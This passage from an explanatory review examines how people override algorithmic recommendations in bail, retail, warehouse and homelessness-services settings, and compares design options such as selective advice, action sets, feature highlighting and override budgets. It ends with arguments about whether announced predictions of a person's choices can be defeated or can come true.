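| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

In both rows, decision makers agreed with the recommendation more often when they saw it, as monotonicity requires, although totals like these can't rule out some defiant decisions. The two shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall share of defendants given bail hardly changed.

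The judge overrode 24.5% of the recommendations that were visible. That might suggest an adherence level of about 75%. But the judge's decisions also matched 69.9% of the hidden recommendations, so seeing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. In the coin-toss model, the adherence level θ then satisfies

0.699 + 0.301 × θ = 0.755.

θ is therefore about 0.19, and the standard error allows for anything from roughly 0.06 to 0.32. Someone who estimated adherence by counting matching decisions would have overstated it about fourfold.

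Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the advice made no statistically significant difference to the number of false negatives, false positives or total mistakes the judge made. They describe these estimates as relatively precise.

The algorithm alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. With new crimes as the outcome, the judge did better than the algorithm if a needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better for the sample as a whole, but if both mistakes are equally bad, the algorithm made significantly more mistakes for non-white defendants. The paper's abstract is less cautious and concludes that replacing the judge with the algorithm gives worse results. The evidence in the judge's favour is stronger for violent crimes, where the preprint reports a ratio of 0.35.

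The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. The model too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. Llama 3 was already available in 2024 and had no information from the hearing, so this is weak evidence about newer systems or about a model given more information on the case.

The trial gives little guidance about when to withhold recommendations from the judge. Among rules that favour showing them for higher-risk defendants, the best one showed them only when the PSA flagged a risk of violence and the other scores were fairly high. It reduced mistakes about new crimes by 1.0 percentage point. But a table in the preprint shows that the best of the rules that favour showing them for lower-risk defendants reduced these mistakes by almost as much, 0.9 points. For missed court dates, the second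 kind of rule did far better, with a reduction of 3.2 points against 0.1.

These results all come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, with a final analysis to follow.

### Other courts

Judges elsewhere seem to respond similarly. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice, mainly from 2010 to 2025 and mainly from the United States. They conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when doing so makes decisions better or worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically, and they warn that their choice of studies may have affected their conclusions.

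Part of the explanation may be that the tools are not very accurate. Researchers often measure a tool by its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. They add that very few studies of such tools report whether the scores are calibrated. A judge who doubts what "high risk" means may therefore find no published evidence on the question.

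Most of these tools are also simple statistical scorecards. The PSA's weights, for example, seem to be rounded results from a standard regression. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The research so far therefore mostly covers how judges treat a short list of scores, and it may not apply to an adviser that can discuss the case with them.

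### Merchants, packers and caseworkers

Businesses can judge whether overrides help by looking at profits or working time. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool that forecast demand. The merchants did so 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet don't specify whether this loss applies to the overridden products or to the whole range.

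The average combines opposite effects, since overrides raised profitability for products in a growth stage and lowered it for products in decline. Kesavan and Kushwaha's results suggest that merchants have information the tool lacks when there is little sales history to learn from, which would fit a model with private information. But a forecast based on little data may simply be poor, so a merchant's rule of thumb could improve on it without any special knowledge of the product.

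A study of Alibaba's warehouses by Sun and others (2022), which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also discuss, gives a clearer picture of why people override recommendations. An algorithm recommended a box size for each order but did not account for items that fold or compress. Workers could see which items did, and some used smaller boxes than recommended. Others chose larger boxes, perhaps because a roomy box takes less effort to fill. Choosing a smaller box uses private information, while choosing a larger one reflects the worker's own aims. The researchers then changed the recommendations for orders they expected workers to override more often than not. Non-adherence fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

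Unhelpful overrides can persist even among rational people. In a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), a doctor finds out whether a machine was right only if she acts, for instance by taking a biopsy. So she may never learn how accurate the machine is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

People may also accept advice they disagree with because they have a limited number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who can depart from a standard rule only so many times. Suppose she has one override left for two days, and each day it has an even chance of helping a family by 10 points and otherwise does nothing. Saving it for tomorrow is worth 5 points on average, so she uses it today if it would gain 10.

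Now suppose the gain is 1 on nine days out of ten and 91 on the tenth. Keeping the override is worth 10 on average, so on nine days out of ten she will follow the rule even though she knows that departing from it would be slightly better that day. Following the rule on those days doesn't mean she thinks it is right.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, multiplying all the gains from overriding by the same number does not change how often a caseworker overrides the algorithm. The rate depends on how the gains are distributed, and a caseworker who expects a few very large gains will wait for them.

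The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. No algorithm was advising the caseworkers, so the researchers reconstructed a standard rule from the housing assignments and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers overrode the rule in favour of a scarce type of housing more often when places had just become free, on Mondays, and early in the financial year. The increase when places became free fits the idea of a limited budget. The researchers acknowledge that the Monday and early-year increases could also come from staffing or from when families arrive.

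### Advice or a second opinion?

Missing outcomes are not a problem in experiments where the researchers know every correct answer. These experiments suggest that advice usually helps people, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others for this finding. They also suggest that the algorithm alone often does better still. *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* (Neuroscience News) reports MIT research in which AI alone was more effective than human–AI teams at making decisions. The teams did best at creative tasks, such as producing text and images.

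Berger and colleagues ask whether people should be shown the AI's answer at all. In their alternative, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this with ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. Most of the data come from studies published between 2019 and 2024, and the AI systems differed from task to task. The researchers simulated a second person breaking ties by combining answers that people had given on their own, then compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice.

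The confirmation tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. In 16 further comparisons, the AI also explained its advice. The tree did better in 11 of these and worse in three. All three came from a task where people had to detect fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time on their own.

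The difference comes from how each method handles disagreement. Out of 100 cases, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of these. People who saw the AI's answer switched to it 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The tie-breakers, who hadn't seen it, sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. These averages imply the following numbers of correct answers:

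| Who or what settles the 34 disagreements | AI was right (21 cases) | AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, always keeping their own answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| The person, switching at random in 29% of cases | 6.0 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| The person, as observed | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People in these experiments switched to the AI's answer in 29% of the disagreements overall. They got more right than they would have by switching equally often at random, so they had some ability to tell when to follow the AI.

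Berger and colleagues analyse these choices with *signal detection theory*, which separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general willingness to take advice. In the standard version, each piece of advice seems more or less trustworthy, and the person accepts it if the impression is strong enough. The ability to discriminate, d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. The acceptance rates above give

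d′ = z(0.34) − z(0.20) ≈ −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43,

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. A person who could not discriminate at all would have a d′ of 0.

With a d′ of 0.43, people would do best by accepting about 91% of the right advice and 82% of the wrong advice. They would then settle 21.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, hardly more than if they always followed the AI. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and rely on the AI too little. By these averages, following the AI more often would bring people close to its accuracy, but to do much better than the AI, they would need to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

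The confirmation tree also does no better than the AI alone in the table, although it did in some of the datasets. If everyone's errors were independent, its accuracy would be

p_H p_AI + p_H² (1 − p_AI) + (1 − p_H) p_AI p_H,

where p_H is a person's accuracy and p_AI the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, and the others cover cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker agrees with that one. With averages of about 69% for people and 77% for the AI, this comes to 81%. The table implies only about 77%, because people tend to find the same cases hard as the AI does.

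The tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so it takes more of people's time than advice does. It also changes what the final say means, because someone always chooses the answer that stands, but nobody considers the AI's answer and decides whether to reject it. A doctor who was the only one to notice something important could be outvoted by the AI and a colleague who missed it.

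### Telling a reason from a coin toss

The evidence suggests that overrides are not pure coin tosses. In Berger and colleagues' data, people were more likely to reject advice when it was wrong, and in the hiring experiment they rejected it mostly where they knew better than the algorithm. The warehouse workers had their own information and their own aims. The coin-toss model still usefully summarises how much advice changes behaviour, as it did for the judge in Wisconsin.

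In court, a reasoned override is much harder to tell from a random one. Imagine 100 defendants for whom an algorithm recommends bail, of whom 35 would commit a crime if released:

| Response to the 100 recommendations | Needless bail | Crimes after release | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose bail every time | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Release half at random | 32.5 | 17.5 | 50 |
| Release the 50 who seem safest | 25 | 10 | 35 |

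Most of the defendants here are harmless, so releasing some of them at random reduces the number of mistakes. The Wisconsin judge imposed needless bail less often than the algorithm, but this alone doesn't show any insight into who is dangerous. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no statistically significant evidence that seeing the recommendations led the judge to override them correctly, whether the algorithm had recommended bail or release.

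Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what influences a judge, beyond the recorded data, into useful information about the case and noise, such as tiredness or a defendant's manner in court. The two can look identical in a single decision, but over many decisions, people released for good reasons should offend less often than people released at random. In the example, 20% of those the judge picked would offend, compared with 35% of the whole group. However, nobody can observe the 35% if only some of the group got bail.

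Comparing judges can help to estimate how many defendants would offend if all were released. Suppose one judge releases 50 of 100 defendants, and 10 of those released offend. A second judge with similar cases releases 80 of 100, and 25 of those offend. The 30 extra releases led to 15 extra offenders. If half of the remaining 20 defendants would also offend, the total is 35. This estimate assumes that the two judges' cases are alike and that the trend continues among people whom neither judge released. Ben-Michael and colleagues list the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang among those that rely on differences between judges in this way. That study compares judges with the algorithm in the cases where the judges overrode it.

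Even a perfect estimate of how overrides affect new crimes would capture only one kind of reason for overriding the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may also consider aims such as deterrence and retribution. An override made for one of those aims could look no better than chance if judged only by the number of new crimes.

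## What can a learning system do for a person who remains free to refuse?

People who see an algorithm's advice often reject it when it is right and sometimes accept it when it is wrong. A designer who leaves them the final say can still change what they see and when they see it. Researchers have studied systems that advise only in some cases and others that point out facts without recommending anything. They have also studied limits on which options a person may choose and how often she may override a rule, both of which take away part of her final say.

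### Advising only when it is likely to help

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), a person first reads a description of a defendant and estimates the risk that he will violate the terms of his release. An *advising policy* then uses her estimate, the algorithm's estimate and the description to determine whether she sees the algorithm's estimate. If she does, she can change her own to anything she likes. Otherwise her first estimate stands.

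The policy learned from 6,250 estimates by 250 people for 500 defendants. The algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's to what happened in only a third of these cases, so constant advice would often have been useless or misleading.

In the main experiment, 1,096 online workers each judged 50 defendants. The quadratic score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect forecaster would get 1. The last column covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first estimate.

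| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the learned policy selected the case | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.80 | – |

The learned policy did better than constant advice while giving advice in only 37% of cases. (The policy in the fifth row needs to know the outcome in advance, so it only shows how much room there is for improvement.)

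About a third of the defendants violated their terms, so someone who ignored the files and answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.78. The learned policy only raised people's scores to that level. Noti and Chen conclude that people with the policy did about as well as the algorithm, partly because they beat it on a second measure, 1 minus the plain error. But that measure favours low answers. Someone who always answered "0%" would have scored about 0.67 on it, more than any group in the experiment.

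Selective advice protected people's own judgement. People without advice estimated the risk at 0% in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were unusually accurate. The algorithm never gave that answer, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped giving it. People who received selective advice from the learned policy still gave it in 11% of cases.

The learned policy also led people to overrate risk less often and underrate it more often. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people with constant advice wrongly gave that rating to 38% of the defendants who committed no violation, compared with 23% for people with the learned policy. But the share of violators rated "low risk" rose from 42% to 51%.

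This may result from how the policy defines helpful advice. It aims to show the algorithm's estimate when that estimate will turn out closer to the outcome than the person's own. Suppose the algorithm correctly puts a group's risk at 40%. For someone who said 60%, the algorithm is closer whenever a defendant causes no trouble, which is 60% of the time, so the policy shows her the estimate. For someone who said 20%, the algorithm is closer only 40% of the time, so the policy withholds the estimate, even though 40% is more accurate than her own. Unless the risk is above one half, such a policy corrects people who are too harsh but not those who are too lenient. Training it on the size of the errors would avoid this.

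People also seem more likely to follow advice when they see it less often. Among people who saw advice in random cases, those who happened to see less of it adopted it more often. Noti and Chen call this the *scarcity effect* and suggest that people get used to constant advice. But the correlation was only −0.23, and the experiment can't show whether rarity explains the much larger gap between 31% and 68% in the table, or, with only 50 cases per person, whether the effect would last for a judge who used the program for years.

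A stronger response to advice helps only if the advice comes at the right moments. People who received advice at random moments adopted it more than twice as often as people who always saw it, but scored lower.

### Should an algorithm advise only where people will listen?

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) presents *TeamRules*, a program that, unlike Noti and Chen's policy, takes into account whether the person will accept the advice. It learns a set of if–then rules and gives a recommendation only if a rule covers the case and the estimated chance that the person will accept is at least 50%.

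In training, each case adds to the program's loss

p × (1 if the resulting decision is wrong) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts the person),

where p is the chance that she would accept contradictory advice. The constant α (alpha) stands for the time and effort of dealing with a contradiction, measured against the harm of a wrong decision. If α is 1, correcting a mistake is never worth the trouble and the program should give no advice.

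Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules only with simulated people. These are the error rates on a set of loan decisions when contradictions take no effort (α = 0):

| Simulated person | Alone | With TeamRules | With rules that always advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only where she is often wrong | 22.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Usually does so, with exceptions | 22.9% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Accepts advice only where she is usually right | 22.0% | 22.0% | 41.2% |

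TeamRules gives no advice to the person in the last row. This spares her the harm that constant advice would do, but she still makes all her original mistakes. The program therefore does not correct people like her, who need correction most.

Withholding advice that she is certain to refuse loses nothing in a single decision, but a 50% cut-off on her chance of accepting also withholds valuable advice that she might accept. When an algorithm contradicts someone on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that in one kind of case the algorithm is right 90% of the time and she accepts 30% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. Every 100 contradictions then correct 27 of her mistakes and cause 3 new ones, for a net gain of 24. In another kind of case, the algorithm is right 60% of the time and she accepts 90% of its advice, so every 100 contradictions correct 54 mistakes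 and cause 36, for a net gain of 18. TeamRules would advise her only in the second kind of case, even though its advice would help more in the first.

The cases without advice will also tend to include her most confident mistakes. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were more confident in their first decision were less likely to accept advice that contradicted it. If she became more willing to listen, a program that withheld advice could not detect the change, just as an adherence estimate that starts too low may never be corrected.

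Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, avoid the cut-off by looking at the final decision. They define the value of showing a person extra information in a case with data x as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x),

where r₀ is the expected loss from her decision without the information and r₁ the expected loss with it. If the designer can show information only in a limited share of cases, the best policy picks those where this value is highest, and never those where it is negative. A warning that most people ignore can still qualify, as long as it corrects enough serious mistakes among the rest.

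To estimate this value, the designer needs decisions made with the information and decisions made without it. Giacchetta and colleagues collect these decisions from different people judging the same cases, so the policy suits an average person and may be wrong for an unusual one.

In the two user studies, people whose advice came from the learned policy did at least as well as people who chose when to ask for it. The results also suggest that people were less likely to follow advice they hadn't requested. A system could allow for this by letting people request advice that the policy would have withheld, which would also keep the policy from being the only control on what they can learn.

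### Narrowing the options

Selective advice still relies on people to recognise good advice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement with a system that blocks the options an AI agent scores poorly. The person must choose from the remaining options, called the *action set*.

The system rescales the scores so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then draws a small random number W and adds it to every score except the best. An action stays in the set if its raised score is within ε of 1. When ε is 1, the person can choose anything. When ε is 0 and W is tiny, she usually gets only the AI agent's first choice.

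The designer has to find the best ε by trial, and W makes this easier. Suppose an action has a score of 0.895. Without W, the set would exclude it until ε reached 0.105 and always include it from then on, so people's results might jump at that point. With W at the noise level used in the experiment, the action appears 13% of the time at ε = 0.09, 62% at ε = 0.10 and always at ε = 0.11.

The only possible sets are the best action, the best two, the best three and so on. A small change in ε therefore makes a small change in how often each set appears. If people choose from a given set in the same way whatever ε is, their average reward v also changes smoothly. Straitouri and colleagues prove that

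|v(ε) − v(ε′)| ≤ L × |ε − ε′|

for some constant L, a property called *Lipschitz continuity*.

Smoothness means that results at one value of ε are informative about nearby values. The search algorithm divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and tests the midpoint of each. It drops intervals whose results are clearly worse than the best, halves the others and repeats. The proven L is too large to be much use here, because with the experiment's settings it limits the change in reward only for differences in ε of about 0.0001 or less. The experiment used a much smaller L, which worked on its data, but the proof's guarantee does not apply to that value.

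To test the system, 1,600 people played a total of 16,000 games with different values of ε. In each game, a fire spread at random across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the score was the number of tiles still healthy at the end. The system faded the burning tiles outside the action set, and players could not select them.

The average reward was highest with ε around 0.1, at 29.65% above that of people playing without restrictions and 2.31% above that of the AI agent alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so these percentages are reductions in losses. For every 100 tiles that unrestricted players lost, the AI agent lost about 72 and players with action sets about 70. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI agent. The remaining gain was statistically significant, but the researchers seem to have picked the best ε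 from the same games they used to measure that gain.

The AI agent had access to the full state of the game, so the players had no private information. They contributed only by choosing well among options with similar scores. Real firefighters might add more, but what they know could also favor a blocked option. A commander who hears that a family is trapped in an area with a low score could not send water there.

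On average, the best ε does at least as well as the person alone and the AI agent alone, because the designer could set ε to 1 or to almost 0. This holds only if people keep choosing as they did in the trials. It also doesn't cover an individual case in which the right option is missing.

### Showing facts without a recommendation

An algorithm can also leave every option open and recommend none of them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* models an algorithm that selects at most k facts from a long file for a person who has no time to read it all. Each fact is true, and she can check it. She and the designer want the same result.

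The best choice of facts depends on how she reads them. A *naive* reader takes them at face value. A *sophisticated* reader also asks why the algorithm chose these facts and left out the others.

Here is one of the paper's examples, recast as a loan application. The file records whether the applicant has missed a payment (1 or 0) and how much he owes in thousands (9 or 0), and all four combinations are equally common. The algorithm can show only one of these facts. It shows the payment record if the sum of the two numbers is odd, and the debt otherwise.

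| Missed payment | Debt | Sum | What the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Debt: 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | Missed payment: 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Missed payment: 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | Debt: 9 |

A sophisticated lender can work out the whole file. If she sees that the applicant has missed no payments, she knows the sum must be odd, so he owes 9. A naive lender who sees the same thing guesses the average debt, 4.5. Her average squared error over all four files is 10.25, but it would be 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the debt. The mismatch gets worse as the possible debt grows. A design for sophisticated readers is therefore fragile, because it depends on people working out a rule that few would guess.

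Such a design can also be infeasible to find. For a naive reader, the algorithm can try every permitted set of facts for each file separately and keep the best. With 43 facts and up to three on display, there are 13,288 sets per file, which a computer can handle. For a sophisticated reader, the meaning of a fact depends on which other files would have produced the same display, so the designer has to plan the displays for all files together. The paper proves that this problem is *NP-hard* even when the algorithm shows a single fact and every fact is a yes or a no, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof shows that a method for solving it would also solve a clustering problem already known to be hard, dividing a set of points into the two tightest possible groups.

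The paper tests designs for naive readers in a simulation with 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. A simulated reader sees some facts about a home and estimates its market value and its other characteristics. Errors are scaled so that a reader who sees no facts has an error of 1.

| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
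| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Showing the reader ten well-chosen facts led to a smaller error than showing all 43. The paper's explanation is that weakly related facts add noise to the reader's estimate. But the algorithm can identify the misleading facts for a particular home, and pick ones that lead the reader towards the right number, only because it has the home's actual value, which it is not allowed to show. Someone valuing a home in practice would not have that value, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit. On the real homes, the simulated sophisticated reader did slightly worse than the naive one because her assumptions about how the facts relate to each other were only roughly right.

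Highlighting lets a person combine the facts she is shown with what she already knows and reach her own conclusion. The designer can still steer her, even with true facts. The paper acknowledges that a designer with different aims could mislead people by leaving facts out, and a naive reader would be the least likely to notice.

### Rationing overrides

An organisation may instead let people depart from a rule, but only so often. This is the situation that Pokharel and colleagues model with their caseworker. She has k overrides left for τ (tau) more periods, including the current one, and should use one now if the gain is at least

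V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the highest total benefit she can expect from a given position. The difference is what one more override would be worth to her from the next period on. For example, if the gain from overriding is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10 each day, these are the smallest gains worth an override:

| Days left | One override left | Two overrides left |
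|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.95 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The decision maker becomes less selective as time runs out and more selective as she uses up her overrides. If gains are all similar in size, she uses her overrides at a fairly steady rate.

The limit never improves decisions in this model, because the caseworker knows each gain exactly and never overrides by mistake. With three days and one override, she can expect to gain 6.95, compared with 15 if she could override every day. A limit would need a reason that this example leaves out, such as a shortage of housing, the time managers need to review overrides, or doubts about her judgement. If she often overrides for poor reasons, a limit might lead her to save her overrides for the cases she is surest about, but Pokharel and colleagues do not test this.

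In the St. Louis records from 2008 to 2014, caseworkers placed families either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. For each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would move a family down to a shelter against the reconstructed rule were 4.8% lower. The odds of moving a family up were 2.1% higher, but that result could be due to chance. Departures from shelters were associated with 2.6% higher odds of moving a family down and 2.9% lower odds of moving one up.

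The overall rate of overrides hardly changed with either kind of vacancy, so caseworkers seem to have redirected their overrides towards whatever was available. Pokharel and colleagues concede that any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity would predict this. The fixed budget is part of their model and isn't in the records, so the data can't show how caseworkers would behave if a manager gave them ten overrides a month.

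### What each design leaves to the person

The designs affect the three senses of freedom differently, and they require different data.

| Design | Open options | Own grounds | Unpredictability | Data the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective advice | All | Yes, and she judges before seeing advice | Kept, though her average response must be predictable | First judgements and true outcomes; for some versions, past responses to advice |
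| Action sets | Only those in the set | Only within the set | Shrinks with the set | Scores for every action and results from many trials |
| Feature highlighting | All | Yes, if the selection is fair | Kept | How the recorded facts vary together, and how people read them |
| Override budget | All until the budget runs out | Only where she spends an override | Lost when the budget runs out | What overrides gain, in order to set a sensible limit |

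The doctor who discovers that a patient has a rare infection missing from the records can treat him if the system only gives selective advice or highlights facts. With an action set, she can treat him only if the treatment scored well enough on the records, which don't mention the infection. With a budget, she can treat him if she has an override left, but she has to weigh using it on him against saving it for a later patient.

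Action sets require the least understanding of the person, since the designer only has to measure how well people do at each ε. But that takes many trials with quick, measurable results, which are easier to get in a game than in a hospital. In one run of the search, the researchers allowed for 30,000 trials, using scores they had already recorded.

Selective advice is subject to the selective labels problem, which Noti and Chen avoided because every defendant in their data had been released. Highlighting does not require records of past decisions, but the designer has to guess whether people will read the facts naively. In St. Louis, nobody could observe the gain from an override, so a manager could not tell from the records alone how many overrides to allow.

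A hospital could combine some of these designs by using action sets but letting each doctor choose a blocked option a few times a month. The patient with the infection would then get his treatment, and the designer would learn from the doctors' choices which options are scored too low. None of these papers tests this combination.

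## Can a person who is shown a prediction always prove it wrong?

TeamRules, the program that withholds advice a person would probably refuse, relies on an estimate of what she will do. She never sees that estimate. If she were shown it, or any other forecast of her decision, she could prove it wrong by doing the opposite.

### Doing the opposite

Suppose a program forecasts whether a doctor will order a test and shows her the forecast before she decides. She wants to prove it wrong.

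1. If the program announces that she will order the test, she doesn't order it.
2. If it announces that she won't, she does.
3. There are only two possible announcements, so whichever one the program makes is false.

Giving the program her plan doesn't help. It can revise its forecast any number of times, but she responds to the one it finally announces. So no program that announces its forecasts can always be right about every possible person.

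The argument doesn't require her decision to be random or uncaused. The encyclopedia article *Self Prediction* points out that a simple machine that nobody would credit with free will can defeat forecasts in the same way. A lamp could do it if it were wired to go off when it receives the message "on" and light up when it receives "off". A bystander who hears the announcement can easily predict what the lamp or the doctor will do.

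### Forecasts kept secret

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, treats all this as familiar. Psychologists, he notes, rarely supposed that they could always announce a prediction without spoiling it. He argues for something stronger, that nobody could correctly predict some people even in secret. His proof has three conditions:

- The person chooses rationally between at least two options and is able to take any of them.
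- She values surprising the forecaster more than the difference between her best and worst options. If ordering the test is worth 10 to her and not ordering it is worth 7, surprise must be worth more than 3.
- She knows what information the forecaster has and can work out what follows from it before she has to choose.

Suppose the forecaster's information correctly implied that she would order the test. She would reach the same conclusion from the same information, and then not order the test. The information must therefore imply a false forecast or none. Scriven adds that a computer could meet these conditions too. He concludes that a decision can have causes that fully explain it afterwards, even though nobody could have used them to predict it.

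Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof relies on a hidden assumption that the forecaster and the person trying to defeat him can both have enough computing power at the same time. This may not be possible, because each has to work out the other's reasoning, including the other's attempt to do the same, so the more calculation one does, the more the other needs. A person with enough computing power can defeat any given forecaster, and a forecaster with enough can predict any given person. They accept that for every forecaster there could be someone who defeats him, but Scriven's proof needs one person who could defeat every forecaster.

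Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* considers deciders that must answer yes or no within a time limit T. Suppose a program could work out any decider's answer within the same limit. With the deciders and problems numbered, one could then build a new decider that takes problem k, uses the program to find decider k's answer, and gives the opposite. The new decider is also on the list, so it has a number. Given the problem with that number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this a *diagonal argument* because it changes the answers along the diagonal of a table of deciders and problems. It shows that any general method of forecasting decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions do.

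But simulating a decider need not take much longer than the decision itself. Aaronson, a computer scientist, notes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that a program can simulate every decider that takes n² steps in only slightly more steps, such as n^2.0001. These results therefore don't prevent one person with a somewhat faster computer from predicting another. She could seal a written forecast in an envelope and let him open it after he has decided. Aaronson thinks that if this worked reliably, it would probably change the other person's view of himself as much as hearing the forecasts in advance.

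Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, use a diagonal argument without a time limit to draw a much bolder conclusion, that a free choice must involve something outside physics. Their proof doesn't support this, because the unpredictable agent in it is itself a computer program. They avoid a contradiction by supposing that the forecasting program runs forever. But the agent waits for the forecast before it acts, so in that case it never decides anything, unlike a doctor, who has to decide before her patient goes home.

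### Announcements that come true

So far the forecasts have been a plain yes or no. A forecaster who announces a probability has more room. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public prediction could come true even though people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work, writes the outcome as a function R of the prediction ŷ. An accurate announcement is then a solution of

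ŷ = R(ŷ).

A *fixed point* is an announced probability that equals the probability resulting from the announcement. Simon's argument that one exists can be drawn as a square, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

Suppose a doctor is told that she will order the test with probability p, and she then orders it with probability 0.9 − 0.8p. The higher p is, the less likely she is to order the test.

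| Announced chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 90% | 18% |
| 18% | 76% |
| 76% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |

The first three rows show a forecaster repeatedly correcting his announcement to match the last result. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani describe how this kind of regress had led people to think that accurate public predictions might be impossible. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p directly avoids the regress and gives an accurate prediction of 50%. With this response, repeated correction would also approach 50%. If her response were 1 − p, a forecaster who began at 90% would alternate between 90% and 10% forever, although 50% would still be accurate.

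The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make the response jump. Suppose a doctor orders a test exactly when the forecaster announces a probability below 50% that she will order it. If he says 49%, she is certain to order it, and if he says 50%, she is certain not to, so every announcement is wrong. If he picked between 49% and 50% at random, she would order the test half the time. His record would then look calibrated to someone who rounds forecasts to the nearest 10%, but each announcement would still be as wrong as before.

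Smooth responses are much more plausible for groups than for individuals. Imagine that 10% of doctors always order the test and 10% never do. Each of the others has a personal threshold, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and orders the test only if the announced figure is below it. If the forecaster announces the same p to everyone, the share who order the test is

0.1 + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.8p.

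This is the same formula as before. The announcement that 50% of doctors will order the test is accurate for the group, even though no announcement about an individual doctor with a threshold would be accurate. With few doctors, the share changes in steps, so the group announcement may be only approximately accurate. The diagonal argument and the fixed-point argument are compatible because the first concerns a person who responds in a fixed way to each announcement, while the second concerns a chance or a share that changes gradually.

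A group's response to a forecast can also jump. Scriven's objection to Simon is that voters may react to who is ahead, which changes suddenly at 50%. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but supporters who make up 5% of the electorate would abandon him if a pollster announced that he would win. Any forecast above 50% then leads to a result of 47%, and any other forecast leads to 52%, so no forecast is right. If only 1% would leave, a forecast of 51% would be right.

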